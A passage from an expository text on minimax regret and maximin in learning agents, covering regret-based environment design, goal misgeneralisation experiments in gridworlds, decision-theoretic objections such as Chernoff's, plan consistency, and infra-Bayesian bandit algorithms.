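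Training can stall early if the designer gets no regret to learn from. In one variant, the designer moved across the grid square by square, deciding at each whether to place something there. The agents learned to solve only mazes with an average path of about 2 steps, compared with about 15 for the standard version. Dennis and colleagues suspect that an untrained designer of this kind builds mostly impossible mazes, which produce no regret and from which neither agent learns.

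Dennis and colleagues also tried to strengthen the antagonist by giving its role to whichever agent in a group was currently doing best. Both versions did worse than PAIRED, although their agents could solve some of the difficult mazes. They point out that the designer can't coordinate with an antagonist that keeps changing, so these versions don't meet the condition of their theorem.

The estimate can also be too high, because it compares the antagonist's best attempt with the protagonist's average. In a maze where each attempt has an even chance of earning 1 or 0 whatever the agent does, the true regret is 0. But if each agent makes four attempts, the antagonist succeeds at least once with probability 15/16, so the estimated regret averages 0.94 − 0.5 = 0.44. A designer would choose this maze over one where the agent could gain 0.4 by learning.

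Later methods do not use an antagonist. Some compare the agent's current payoff in an environment with the highest payoff it has earned there. If the environment is simple enough, a program can calculate the best attainable payoff exactly. Experiments on goal misgeneralisation, described below, show how much the choice of method matters.

### When training stalls

Even with a perfect estimate of regret, an agent can stop learning while it still performs badly outside the environments it is training in. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward et al., 2024) attributes this to environments where the agent can't reduce its regret any further.

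Suppose two mazes look identical to the agent. Each has two doors, the agent has time to open only one, and the goal is behind the left door in one maze and the right door in the other. The comparator is told which maze it is in, so it opens the correct door and earns 1. The agent can do no better than toss a coin, so its worst-case regret is at least 0.5. Now add a third maze, which the agent recognises at once and where practice could cut its regret from 0.4 to 0. A regret-maximising adversary keeps choosing the first two mazes because 0.5 is more than 0.4. The agent can't improve on those mazes, and it never gets the practice it needs to learn the third.

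The minimax-regret rule is at fault because it ranks policies only by their largest regret. Any policy that tosses a coin between the doors counts as optimal if its regret in the third maze is at most 0.5. Similarly, maximin could not distinguish between policies when both bandit arms were unknown, because every policy had the same worst case.

Beukman and colleagues propose a stricter rule, Bayesian level-perfect minimax regret, which selects among the minimax-regret policies. In the example, this rule would keep a regret of 0.5 at the doors and then reduce the largest regret in the remaining mazes. They prove that their training algorithm, ReMiDi, produces such a policy if it converges. In their experiments, ReMiDi kept improving the agent after ordinary regret-based training had stopped doing so.

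### Learning the wrong goal

An agent can become very capable in training and still learn a goal its developers didn't intend. Suppose a mouse trains in mazes where the cheese is almost always in the top left corner. Going to the cheese and going to the corner then earn nearly the same reward, but a mouse that has learned to go to the corner will run past the cheese when the cheese is somewhere else. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) examines whether training on high-regret environments prevents it.

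Each environment is called a level, and the unintended goal is called the proxy goal. A level is distinguishing if an agent could pursue the proxy goal perfectly and still fall well short on the true goal. In the maze example, these are mostly the levels where the cheese is away from the corner. The mouse sees the whole maze, so it has full information about its level. It goes wrong because distinguishing levels are rare in training.

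Suppose payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and 1 per cent of the training levels are distinguishing. Developers train on random levels and stop when the average payoff is within 0.02 of the best possible. A mouse that always runs to the corner loses nothing in 99 per cent of levels and at most 1 in the others. Its average loss is therefore at most 0.01, which is within the tolerance, so it passes. If the cheese is never in the corner after deployment, the same mouse may lose almost all of the possible payoff. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that such a policy always passes when the share of distinguishing levels is no larger than the tolerance, but the theorem does not establish how often training will produce one.

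Under minimax regret, the tolerance applies to the worst-case regret. Because the mouse sees the level, one policy can be optimal in every level, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is 0. A policy within 0.02 of this has a regret of at most 0.02 in each level, and therefore in any mixture of levels the mouse might meet in use. The mouse that runs to the corner does not meet this bound, because its regret is large wherever the cheese is close by and away from the corner. If the adversary doesn't find the worst level, the guarantee weakens only by the difference between the regret in that level and the regret in the level it found.

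The two theorems use the same tolerance for very different tasks. A mouse within 0.02 of the best average payoff may fail completely in one level out of fifty, whereas a worst-case regret of 0.02 rules out complete failure in any solvable level. The worst-case standard is much harder to meet, and the theorem doesn't show that training will meet it. The guarantee also depends on whether the agent can tell the levels apart. If it can't, Abdel Sadek and colleagues have to add the gap between the unavoidable regret in the worst case and the unavoidable regret in use. With the two doors, this gap can be as large as 0.5, which is the same problem that makes training stall.

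The argument also depends on the adversary being able to reach distinguishing levels and on the reward in those levels being correct. The developers don't need to know what the proxy goal is or which levels would expose it, but they must reward the mouse for getting the cheese wherever it is. In a more complicated task, the rare cases may be the ones where the developers specified the reward badly.

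### Three tests with rare levels

Abdel Sadek and colleagues built three grid environments and varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from one in 100,000 to one in ten. They also tried shares of zero and 100 per cent. After training, they tested the agents almost entirely on distinguishing levels.

| Environment | True goal | Proxy goal | Most training levels | Share of distinguishing levels needed with random training |
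|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top left corner | Cheese in that corner | About 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | Cheese on the dish | About 1% |
| Keys and Chests | Open chests | Collect keys | 3 keys and 10 chests | About 10% |

In Keys and Chests, each chest uses up one key. Collecting every key is a sensible habit when there are few keys, but it wastes time when there are 10 keys and only 3 chests. In Cheese on a Dish, the agent's observations included the dish's position six times to make the proxy goal easier to learn.

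With random training and too few distinguishing levels, the agents performed well on the ordinary levels but skilfully pursued the proxy goal on the distinguishing ones. The thresholds are higher than one might expect. Abdel Sadek and colleagues report that in an earlier experiment with a different game, it was enough for 2 per cent of the levels to be distinguishing.

The experiments compared random training with two regret-based methods. Prioritised level replay samples random levels, estimates the agent's regret in each, and stores those with the highest regret for further practice. A rare level that exposes the wrong goal can therefore come up repeatedly. ACCEL also makes small random changes to the stored levels and keeps the new versions if they have high regret. In the main experiments, these changes never moved the cheese away from the corner or the dish, or altered the number of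 keys and chests, so ACCEL could make more levels that expose the wrong goal only by changing ones that random sampling had already found.

For each method, the researchers estimated the best attainable payoff in two ways. They used the highest payoff the agent had ever earned in the level, and they separately calculated the true maximum from the map, which is possible in a small grid but not in most real tasks.

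In most cases the regret-based methods chose distinguishing levels far more often than random sampling, and their agents learned the true goal at shares where randomly trained agents did not. In Cheese in the Corner, all of them succeeded at a share of 1 per cent, while random training required about 10 per cent. ACCEL with the calculated maximum did best, largely avoiding the wrong goal in all three environments at every share above zero, even one in 100,000. Prioritised replay with the estimated maximum was the least reliable regret-based method overall.

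When the share was zero, regret-based training failed too, because it never found a distinguishing level to train on. In further experiments, ACCEL's changes could create distinguishing levels, for example by moving the cheese. ACCEL could then prevent the agent from learning the wrong goal even if none of the original training levels were distinguishing. So an adversary that can make new levels doesn't have to sample a distinguishing level, provided that its changes can produce one.

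In Keys and Chests, ACCEL with the estimated maximum did worse than random training. In a level with only three chests, the agent seldom earns a high payoff by chance, so its best result understates what is possible and its estimated regret is too small. The adversary then avoids the levels that the agent most needs to train on. This bias hurt ACCEL's performance more than that of prioritised replay, apparently because ACCEL can also change levels, which gave it more ways to act on a bad estimate.

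A more capable adversary helps only if it also estimates regret well. In Keys and Chests, the more flexible adversary did better with exact regret but worse with biased regret. This qualifies an argument by Abdel Sadek and colleagues, who expect more capable AI systems to be better at finding the rare situations that expose a wrong goal, so that regret-based training would improve as goal misgeneralisation became more dangerous.

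Abdel Sadek and colleagues also find that a payoff-minimising adversary can fail to correct a wrong goal when the best payoff in some levels is low. In the three-maze example, a mouse that seeks the cheese and a mouse that seeks the corner both earn 0 in the maze where walls cut off the cheese, so training there doesn't favour the true goal. The random generator in their experiments produced such mazes, and the regret-based methods quickly discarded them.

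### Computing the worst-case prior

None of these methods is certain to reach the minimax-regret policy, and in large environments nobody can check how close they come. Kleine Buening and colleagues studied problems small enough for them to calculate or closely approximate the worst-case prior. Their agents don't know which environment they are in and must find out as they act, so training also determines how much they explore.

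The first problem studied was a two-armed bandit in which each arm gives a reward of 1 with an unknown fixed probability and 0 otherwise. Rewards lose 10 per cent of their value with each round of delay. For any prior of the kind considered, the Gittins index, a standard method, gives the agent's best reply. This made it possible to search for the prior that maximizes the regret of that reply.

Regret was highest when the agent had no reason to prefer either arm at the start. The worst prior in the search was the same for both arms and close to uniform, but with somewhat more weight near 0 and 1. It gives each arm about a 13 per cent chance of having a reward probability below 0.1, compared with 10 per cent under a uniform prior. With more arms or more patient agents, the weight shifted towards the middle, making the arms more alike. This fits the lower bound for bandits, where the worst-case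 arms also become harder to tell apart as the game gets longer. The search covered only independent Beta priors, so a prior outside that family might be worse.

A further experiment used small random environments and five-round games, which allowed exact solutions. With two possible environments, the minimax-regret policy was again a mixture of two best replies to the worst-case prior, as in the example with one known and one unknown arm. Kleine Buening and colleagues then generated five sets of 16 environments and compared the minimax-regret policy with one that was optimal for a uniform prior. The minimax-regret policy's worst-case regret can't be higher, by definition, but they found that it was substantially lower. An agent that treats all environments as equally likely can therefore have high regret in some of them, even though its prior seems neutral.

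One experiment used a training loop much like PAIRED's for infinitely many environments, each with five states, two actions and 1,000 rounds. The loop draws environments from the current prior, adjusts the policy to lower its regret, and adjusts the prior to raise that regret. These environments are simple enough that the loop can calculate the best attainable payoff, so it needs no antagonist.

The resulting policy was tested under six priors, including the uniform one, the approximate worst case and one that put all its weight on a single standard test problem. Across the six, it was more robust than both an agent trained for the uniform prior and an agent trained only to reply to the final worst-case prior. This suggests that the difference between a best reply to that worst-case prior and a minimax-regret policy matters in practice. An agent trained only on the adversary's final selection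 may do poorly on environments that the adversary dropped earlier. The loop is not guaranteed to find the true worst case here, so the policy could still do poorly under a prior outside the six.

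## Plans over several steps and changing sets of options

In most of the cases so far, minimax regret has led an agent to learn where maximin would not. But minimax regret has faults that appear when the agent's options change or when it has to act in several steps. Adding an option that the agent would never take can reverse its choice between two others. And a plan with the smallest worst-case regret at the start can look wrong to the agent halfway through, even if it has learned nothing since.

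### An option that nobody takes

According to Manski, the statistician Herman Chernoff raised the best-known objection in 1954. Suppose an agent that can't randomise must choose between a and b, whose payoffs depend on which of two states is true. Later a third option, c, becomes available.

| Option | Payoff in state 1 | Payoff in state 2 | Worst regret without c | Worst regret with c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
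| a | 6 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| b | 3 | 8 | 3 | 9 |
| c | 12 | 0 | – | 8 |

Without c, minimax regret picks b. With c on the list, the agent could have had 12 in state 1, so b falls 9 short there and a only 6, and the rule picks a. Adding c reverses the choice even though the agent never takes c. This violates independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires an agent that picks an option from a list to still pick it when other options are removed. Maximin picks a both times, because adding c leaves the lowest payoffs of a and b at 4 and 3.

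Randomising would change this example, because an agent that takes b with probability 0.55 and c otherwise expects 7.05 in state 1 and 4.4 in state 2, which beats a in both. But the objection still applies in other cases. In the one-round game with a known arm K that pays 0.5 and an unknown arm U that pays 0 or 1, the agent tries U with probability 0.5. Now add an arm that pays 1.4 if U pays 1, and −1 if U pays 0. The agent never plays the new arm, but it now tries U with probability 0.9. If the new arm instead pays 0.9 when U pays 0, and −1 when U pays 1, the probability of trying U drops to 0.1.

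*Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (Halpern and Leung, 2013) gives a case in which an unused option stops an agent from gathering information. A delivery robot carrying 1,000 cupcakes has fallen down some stairs and broken either one or ten of them. The client will tolerate one broken cupcake but not ten, so continuing the delivery earns 10,000 if one is broken and loses 10,000 if ten are. Going back for new cupcakes earns 0. The robot can also pay 4,999 to open the container, count the broken cupcakes, and then do whichever is better.

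Counting has a worst regret of 4,999, against 10,000 for each of the others, so the robot counts. Then Halpern and Leung add an option with twice the gains and losses of continuing. The worst regret from counting rises to 14,999, while that from continuing stays at 10,000. If the robot can't randomise, it now continues without looking. (A maximin robot never looks either. It goes back both times.)

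An exploring agent is especially exposed to this problem because exploring includes finding out what it could do. Whenever it thinks of a policy that would beat all the others in some environment, the best attainable payoff there rises. This may change its ranking of the policies it already had, even though it has learned nothing about which environment it is in. Far-fetched ideas have the largest effect. If the agent with options a and b imagines one that pays 1,000 in state 1 and −2,000 in state 2, the worst regrets of a and b become 994 and 997. Both occur in state 1, so the advantage of b in state 2 no longer affects the choice. Halpern and Leung have to assume an upper bound on the payoffs in any list of options, since regret would otherwise be infinite. Anyone who supplies the agent with options could also steer it by adding decoys.

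A new option has no effect if, in every state, some existing option does at least as well. An agent can therefore think up any number of such options without changing its choice.

### What each rule gives up

Maximin avoids these reversals but violates von Neumann–Morgenstern independence. Stoye (2011) derives the main rules of statistical decision theory from axioms about how an agent's choices should fit together. He finds that independence is the axiom that selects minimax regret over maximin. Suppose a coin toss gives the agent some fixed option on heads and its choice of f or g on tails. By this axiom, an agent that prefers f to g outright should also prefer f in the gamble, because heads gives it the same thing either way.

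The numbers in the table show how maximin fails this test. Suppose a coin flip gives the agent c on heads, and a choice of a or b on tails. With a, its expected payoffs are 9 in state 1 and 2 in state 2. With b, they are 7.5 and 4. A maximin agent prefers a when it chooses between a and b outright, but with the coin it prefers b, because c yields 0 in state 2 and b makes up for it there. A minimax-regret agent prefers b in both cases, since the worst regrets with the coin are 2 for a and 1.5 for b, half of what they were without it. The payoff from c cancels because it adds equally to what the agent gets and to what it could have had.

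Halpern and Leung compare the rules on these and other axioms. The main differences are below, with an agent that maximises expected payoff under a single prior included for comparison.

| Condition | Single prior | Minimax regret | Maximin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding an option never changes the ranking of two others | Yes | No | Yes |
| Mixing every option with the same third one leaves the ranking unchanged | Yes | Yes | Only if the third option pays the same in every state |
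| A mixture of two equally good options is at least as good as either | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The Bayesian agent meets all three conditions, but it needs a prior. Stoye (2011), in *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences*, uses the reversals to test whether an agent relies on a single prior. If adding an option changes how the agent ranks two others, that is evidence that it doesn't.

### Plans that the agent later abandons

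In the ten-round game with arms K and U, the minimax-regret plan is to try U in round 1 with probability 10/11 and otherwise never. Suppose the agent draws "never" and plays K in round 1. It has learned nothing about U, and nine rounds remain. If it now applies the rule to those nine rounds alone, it gets the solution to a nine-round game, which is to try U at once with probability 9/10. In round 3 the probability is 8/9, and so on down to 1/2 in the last round. The chance that the agent never tries U is

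1/11 × 1/10 × 1/9 × … × 1/2,

or about one in 40 million.

An agent that recalculates will therefore almost surely try U, and its regret if U pays 0 is almost 0.5. The original plan kept the worst regret to about 0.45 by leaving a 1-in-11 chance of never trying U.

The agent changes its mind because the least favourable prior changes. In the ten-round game, U has a 1/11 chance of being the good arm under this prior. An agent that kept this prior would play K in round 2, because nine rounds are too few to make trying U worthwhile at those odds. An agent that recalculates in effect switches to the least favourable prior for nine rounds, under which the chance is 1/10, although it has seen no evidence about U.

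The loss is small in this game, and an agent that can't randomise avoids it, because it tries U in round 1 anyway. Recalculating can do more harm when it leads the agent to skip a costly step. Halpern and Leung (2015), in *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems*, describe a student with an exam in two days who doesn't know whether it will be easy or hard. These payoffs fit their conditions:

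| Plan | Easy exam | Hard exam | Worst regret on day 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study both days | 0 | 6 | 5 |
| Play, then study | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Play both days | 5 | 2 | 4 |

The student plans to play on day 1 and study on day 2. On day 2, she can no longer study both days, so she compares only the two remaining plans. Her worst regret is now 2 if she studies and 1 if she plays, so she plays again. If she had kept studying both days in the comparison, her worst regrets would still be 3 for studying and 4 for playing, and she would have studied. A maximin student doesn't change her plan, because playing and then studying guarantees her the most whether she compares the plans on day 1 or day 2.

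Halpern and Leung prove that an agent never reverses its plan in this way if it keeps every option it started with in the comparison and receives no new information. They explain that the agent has to keep these options because two problems can look identical after the first step but require different second steps, if the agent passed up different options in each. An agent that ignores the options it passed up must act the same way in both problems, so it departs from its plan in one of them.

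However, their result doesn't apply to the randomised plan for arm U, since it covers only plans that don't randomise. Over the whole game, an agent that played K in round 1 has a regret of 5 if it never tries U and U pays 1. If it tries U in round 2, its regret is 0.5 whatever U pays, so it tries U for certain. To keep to its original plan, the agent would have to keep counting what it would have earned if its random draw had gone the other way.

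New information can also cause a reversal, even if the agent still considers every option it has forgone. In another of Halpern and Leung's examples, the student learns after day 1 whether the exam is hard. Under a version of the rule that gives some priors more weight than others, she plans to play on day 1 and study on day 2, but whatever she learns about the exam, she then prefers to play on day 2.

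### Solving a problem backwards

A common way to plan over several steps is to work backward from the last one. For each situation that could arise there, the planner finds the action with the best worst-case payoff and records that payoff. It then uses the recorded values as the payoffs for the step before, and repeats this until it reaches the first step.

For maximin, this method gives the right answer if the set of possible environments is rectangular. This means that if we take a possible environment and replace the probabilities that follow one action in one situation with any others allowed there, the result is also a possible environment. The worst probabilities for each step can then occur together, so the worst case for the whole plan combines the worst cases for its steps.

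Regret doesn't split up in this way, because it depends on the best policy for each environment, which may pass through situations that the agent's own plan never reaches. Nature therefore has to make the agent's path bad and some other path good at the same time, and its worst choice at one step depends on its choices at the others. Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, point out that in planning problems with unknown rewards, a step-by-step method would give nature too much power, because nature could set the rewards separately at each stage. In the ten-round game, it could give U a reward of 0 if the agent tries it and 1 if the agent doesn't, although no single arm fits both. They instead solve for the whole plan at once, with programs that hold the rewards fixed over time. Their method needs few iterations, but each can take a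 lot of computation.

Alvarez and Ferrando (2026), in *Sharp Causal Bounds for Dynamic Treatment Regimes*, choose maximin for this reason. A dynamic treatment regime is a rule for treating a patient over several visits, depending on the patient's condition at each. Researchers often have to evaluate such rules from medical records. Something unrecorded, such as a sudden flare of symptoms, may have influenced both the doctor's choice and the patient's next condition, so the records only put bounds on the treatment's effect on that condition. Alvarez and Ferrando assume that these unrecorded factors don't last from one visit to the next. They prove that the possible environments then form a rectangular set, so the planner can find the maximin regime by working backwards. They reject minimax regret because it "couples a regime's evaluation to every other regime's value".

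In one of their examples, patients have a low, medium or high level of a biomarker, and a low level at the end is best. Of the patients who start at the medium level, 70 per cent received intensive treatment and 30 per cent standard treatment. Taken at face value, the records favour standard treatment, with an expected score of 0.68 against 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1. But 70 per cent of these patients never had standard treatment, and they might all have done badly on it. In the worst case, standard treatment scores 0.48 and intensive treatment 0.55, so maximin picks intensive. At all three starting levels, maximin picks the treatment that most patients received, because fewer patients' outcomes on that treatment are unknown.

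Only the first visit is uncertain in this example, so the regrets are easy to calculate. For patients at the medium level, standard treatment could score from 0.48 to 0.73, and intensive treatment from 0.55 to 0.66. If any combination of these scores is possible, the worst regret is 0.171 for standard treatment and 0.179 for intensive. A minimax-regret planner would pick standard treatment, or give each treatment to about half the patients if splitting is allowed. The two rules therefore lead to different care for the same patients. Alvarez and Ferrando's objection is about computation, so it doesn't settle which choice is better.

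A maximin agent can also abandon its plans when the set of environments isn't rectangular. In the gamble that gives c on heads and a choice of a or b on tails, the agent plans to take b, because this guarantees it 4 instead of 2. If the coin lands tails, it compares a with b directly and takes a, which lowers its guarantee, as judged before the toss, from 4 to 2. The minimax-regret agent prefers b both before and after the toss.

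The set isn't rectangular here because the state is the same whichever way the coin lands. Making it rectangular would require adding two environments, one in which heads brings state 1 and tails brings state 2, and one in which the reverse happens. The maximin agent would then plan from the start to take a and keep to that plan. But it would be guarding against something that can't happen, and in the two real states it would still guarantee itself only 2.

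Rectangular sets can also make learning worthless. In the earlier example, where one of two unknown arms was sure to pay 1 and the other 0, a maximin agent explored because one trial revealed which arm was good. If Nature can choose the good arm afresh in each round, a trial reveals nothing about later rounds, and exploring guarantees no more than arm K. Halpern and Leung describe a coin whose chance of heads lies between 0.25 and 0.75. If the agent treats the flips as independent under each of its priors and updates each prior separately, a hundred flips leave this range unchanged. They note that uncertainty in practice often isn't rectangular.

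According to Halpern and Leung, Epstein and Schneider proved that a maximin agent with a rectangular set of priors follows its plan, and Hayashi proved a similar result for regret, assuming that forgone options stay in the comparison. Hayashi shows that if those options are dropped, the agent must act on a single prior at every step after the first. His result is compatible with Alvarez and Ferrando's objection because they measure regret against different comparators. Hayashi's comparator is the best choice given how every chance event will turn out, so the best payoff in each state is a fixed number, and minimising regret amounts to subtracting that number from the state's payoffs and then applying maximin. If the comparator is the best choice given only the probabilities, the best payoff changes whenever Nature changes them.

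### Committing to a plan, or accepting the dependence

One response to the problem of abandoned plans is for the agent to choose a complete policy before the first step and then carry it out. This fits the definition of minimax regret, which ranks whole policies and doesn't require the agent to choose again. In the ten-round game, the agent would make its random draw before round 1 and stick to the result, which keeps its worst regret at 0.45. A maximin agent also needs to commit in advance in the gamble with c, and infra-Bayesian agents likewise commit to a policy at the start.

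Commitment may force the agent to refuse a trial in round 2 that it would probably run if the game began there. It also covers only the options the agent knew about when it chose. If a new arm appears in round 5 and the policy has no instructions for it, the agent has to recalculate, and Chernoff's problem arises again.

An agent that can't commit can still predict its later choices and plan around them, which Halpern and Leung call sophistication. On day 1, a sophisticated student would realise that she won't study on day 2 if she plays first. Her remaining options are to study both days, with a worst regret of 5, or play both days, with a worst regret of 4. She plays both days, as before, but no longer expects to study.

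A defender of minimax regret can respond to Chernoff's objection by accepting that regret should depend on what was available. On this view, c is relevant to the choice between a and b because it shows how much the agent could gain in state 1. Halpern and Leung observe that people do think this way, for example when they compare a job offer with what a different career might have brought them, but this doesn't show that it is wise. The argument seems strongest for options the agent could really have used, and weak for those listed only because someone thought of them. A designer who accepts it has to decide deliberately which policies belong in the comparator, since each addition can change what the agent does.

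Evidence can weaken this dependence. Halpern and Leung propose weighting each prior by how well it predicted the data and multiplying its expected regret by that weight. If a passer-by truthfully tells the delivery robot that the first 100 cupcakes are intact, the weight of the ten-broken hypothesis falls from 1 to about 0.39. The worst weighted regret from continuing is then about 3,900, less than the 4,999 from counting, so the robot continues. If it hears that 991 are intact, only the one-broken hypothesis remains. The robot then maximises its expected payoff, so an option it doesn't take can no longer change its ranking of the others. The method requires a source of data that stays the same over time, and the agent still has to collect the data.

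## Infra-Bayesian agents

In the problems so far, the agent's list of possible environments has included the true one. An agent in the physical world can't count on this, because the world is far more complex than any model the agent could hold and contains the agent itself, along with people and programs that may be just as complex. Infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning that grew out of research on AI safety, handles this case with hypotheses that describe part of the world and leave the rest open. The theory uses maximin to value each hypothesis and regret to judge how well an agent learns. An agent that learns well by this standard will try an unknown option that maximin alone would rule out.

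### Hypotheses that leave things open

Most guarantees for learning algorithms assume realizability, meaning that the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses. Without it, a policy can have low regret under every hypothesis and still behave badly in the true environment. Suppose an agent earns 1 for action L and 0 for action R in every round, and also sees a signal, 0 or 1, that its actions don't influence. Its hypotheses cover only environments in which each signal is drawn independently with the same probabilities. One policy plays R while the signals alternate 0, 1, 0, 1, and switches permanently to L when the pattern breaks. Under every hypothesis the pattern soon breaks, so the policy's expected regret is at most about 2.2. But if the real signals always alternate, the policy plays R in every round and earns nothing.

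An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can describe part of the world and leave the rest open. An example is "every other signal is 1, and the rest can be anything." Formally, a hypothesis gives each action a credal set, which is a closed and convex set of probability distributions over what the agent may observe. In each round, Nature picks any distribution from the set for the action taken, and its choice can depend on everything that has happened so far. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) gives the example of a household robot. Fixed probabilities work fairly well for describing the robot's own movements and the objects it handles, but the robot can only put limits on what people will do, and people may react to how it treated them before. Several hypotheses can be true at once, since a vague hypothesis is still true when a more precise version of it is true.

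### From minimax regret to maximin

In an early version of the theory, "Bayes-Savage agents" had incomplete hypotheses of this kind and followed Savage's rule, choosing the policy with the smallest worst-case regret. The argument against maximin was that, with two unknown arms, every policy has the same guarantee, so the rule doesn't determine what the agent does. Minimax regret leads to something like UCB, a standard algorithm that plays the arm with the highest optimistic estimate. Because a minimax-regret agent can abandon its plans halfway, these agents had to fix their whole policy in advance.

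The next version switched to maximin, mainly because the mathematics was simpler. It dealt only with forecasting problems, in which the agent's actions affect neither what happens nor what the agent sees, and the agent sees everything. The agent doesn't need to explore in such problems, so maximin's tendency to freeze does no harm. The main theorem was that if the true environment fits one of the agent's hypotheses, the agent eventually earns at least as much as that hypothesis guarantees. The plan was to return to minimax regret later. Later infra-Bayesian work on bandits, where the agent does have to explore, used regret again in a different form.

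### Regret against a guarantee

Let V(H) be the most that an agent can guarantee itself per round if it knows that hypothesis H is true:

V(H) = the maximum, over actions, of the lowest expected payoff that H allows for that action.

The infra-Bayesian regret of a policy π under H over T rounds is

T × V(H) − the minimum of U(π, μ) over all environments μ that fit H.

Savage's regret, B(μ) − U(π, μ), compares the agent's policy π with a policy chosen with full knowledge of the environment μ. Infra-Bayesian regret instead uses a policy chosen knowing only H, to do as well as possible in the worst case that H allows. Its benchmark is therefore the same in every environment that fits H, however favorable that environment is.

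An infra-Bayesian learner tries to keep this regret low under every hypothesis on its list. This rule is minimax regret in Savage's sense if each hypothesis completely describes a single environment, and maximin if the list has only one hypothesis. It can fall anywhere between the two, depending on how the designer groups environments into hypotheses.

Suppose arm A always gives a reward of 0.5 and the agent has two hypotheses about arm B. Under H1, B gives a reward between 0.2 and 0.9 in each round. Under H2, the reward is between 0.6 and 0.9. An agent that knows only H1 can guarantee 0.5 per round by playing A, while one that knows H2 can guarantee 0.6 by playing B. Over T rounds, always playing A therefore has no regret under H1 but a regret of 0.1T under H2, so a learner has to find out what rewards B gives.

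The agent can play B until it yields less than 0.6, and then play A for the rest of the game. Under H2, B never yields less than 0.6, so the agent gets at least that much every round. Under H1, the worst case is a reward of 0.2 in the first round, where the agent loses 0.3 once relative to playing A. If Nature chooses rewards of at least 0.6 for a while before that, the agent gains at least 0.1 in each of those rounds. For T = 100, the worst-case regrets are as follows.

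| Policy | Infra-Bayesian regret under H1 | Infra-Bayesian regret under H2 | Savage's regret under H1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always play A | 0 | 10 | 40 |
| Always play B | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Play B until it pays below 0.6, then A | 0.3 | 0 | 39.9 |

If the agent can randomise, it can do slightly better by testing B with probability T/(T + 3) and otherwise never playing it. This probability comes from the earlier formula for one known and one unknown arm, with 0.2 and 0.6 as the unknown arm's possible payoffs.

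If the agent instead pools the hypotheses into one and applies maximin, it never tests B. Every environment that fits H2 also fits H1, so the pooled hypothesis is H1, and any test of B might earn 0.2 where A would have earned 0.5. Both agents consider the same environments possible, but the learner tests B only because H2 is listed as a separate hypothesis, which gives it a higher guarantee to meet.

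The last column shows losses that infra-Bayesian regret does not count. Suppose B yields 0.2 in round 1 and 0.9 in every later round. The testing agent abandons B after round 1 and then collects 0.5 a round, while an agent that knew the payoffs would collect 0.9. Savage's regret is therefore about 0.4T, but the infra-Bayesian regret is only 0.3, because H1 guarantees no more than 0.5 a round. However, Savage's comparator knows B's payoff in every round, and as with adversarial bandits, learning cannot lower the worst-case regret against a comparator that strong.

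The designer could improve the list of hypotheses by adding that B pays at least 0.6 in all but ten rounds. The agent could then keep playing B until B has paid less than 0.6 eleven times. This would raise the worst regret under H1 from 0.3 to 3.3, but if B pays 0.2 once and then 0.9, the agent would stay with B and miss almost no reward.

A single bad payoff can rule out a hypothesis only because the hypotheses limit every payoff. Usually they limit only averages. Suppose B pays either 1 or 0, and the chance of a 1 lies between 0.2 and 0.9 under H1 and between 0.6 and 0.9 under H2. A single 0 is then only weak evidence against H2, so the agent should leave B only when its total payoff from n plays of B falls below 0.6n − √(n ln T), where T is the number of rounds. Under H2 the agent will almost never leave by mistake. Under H1 Nature may pay well at first to keep the agent on B, but this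 also raises the agent's total. The regret under H1 is at most 2.5 ln T + 0.5, or about 24 over 10,000 rounds.

The agent can also assign prior probabilities to its hypotheses and maximise the weighted average of their worst-case payoffs. If H2 has probability w, the test gains 0.1T with probability w and loses 0.3 otherwise, so it is worthwhile when T is above 3(1 − w)/w. If w is 1 per cent, the test is worthwhile in any game of 298 rounds or more. More generally, if some family of policies can learn every hypothesis on a countable list, then an agent that is optimal for a prior giving each hypothesis positive probability will also learn them all as its horizon grows.

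Another way to soften maximin is the Hurwicz rule, which gives some weight to the best case. It values an action at t times its worst expected payoff plus 1 − t times its best. With H1 alone and t = 0.5, arm B is worth 0.55 in a single round, so the agent plays it. A maximin agent would make the same choice if it believed that B's expected payoff lay between 0.55 and 0.9, the range we get by averaging each possible expected payoff with the best one. One can always rewrite the Hurwicz rule as maximin over a narrower credal set in this way, so someone who finds maximin too pessimistic can keep maximin and change the hypotheses.

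### Many arms and hidden causes

With only a few arms, EXP3 already keeps infra-Bayesian regret low. If H is true, some arm has an expected total of at least T × V(H), so EXP3's bound on regret against the best single arm also bounds its infra-Bayesian regret, under every hypothesis at once. EXP3 does not use the hypotheses as input. But the bound grows with the number of arms, so it is no use when there are infinitely many.

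*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) gives the example of a program that sets a city's traffic lights each day. In a simple version, two roads lead out of a residential area, one to the beach and one to the cinema, and a third road crosses both. The expected number of trips on the third road is constant, and so is the expected total of trips to the beach and the cinema. The program is given this information but not the two numbers. The split between beach and cinema trips can change from day to day with the weather, the films on show or the lights themselves. The split has no fixed probabilities, so a model that assumes them doesn't fit. Standard methods for adversarial problems with infinitely many arms don't fit either, because they need waiting times to vary smoothly with the settings, and drivers may abruptly change their habits when a red light gets too long. The comparator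 is the best fixed setting of the lights for the worst possible split.

Kosoy's algorithm, IUCB (imprecise upper confidence bound), repeats three steps:

1. Of the hypotheses it has not yet discarded, it picks the one with the highest guarantee V(H).
2. It plays the best arm for that hypothesis again and again, and averages the outcomes, until the average is precise enough to narrow the list substantially.
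3. It discards every hypothesis that does not fit the average to within the margin of error.

The algorithm is optimistic about which hypothesis is true but pessimistic about what Nature will do under it. If its hypotheses were H1 and H2, it too would start with arm B, because H2 has the higher guarantee.

Kosoy proves that the regret of IUCB grows no faster than √T, apart from logarithmic factors, under every hypothesis in the class. The number of arms doesn't enter the bound. There are four conditions:

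- Each credal set must depend only on the expected outcome.
- It must restrict that expected outcome by linear equations, such as "beach trips plus cinema trips average 0.7".
- The reward must be a convex function of the outcome and must not change too steeply.
- A finite number of unknown parameters must describe the whole class, and they must enter the equations linearly.

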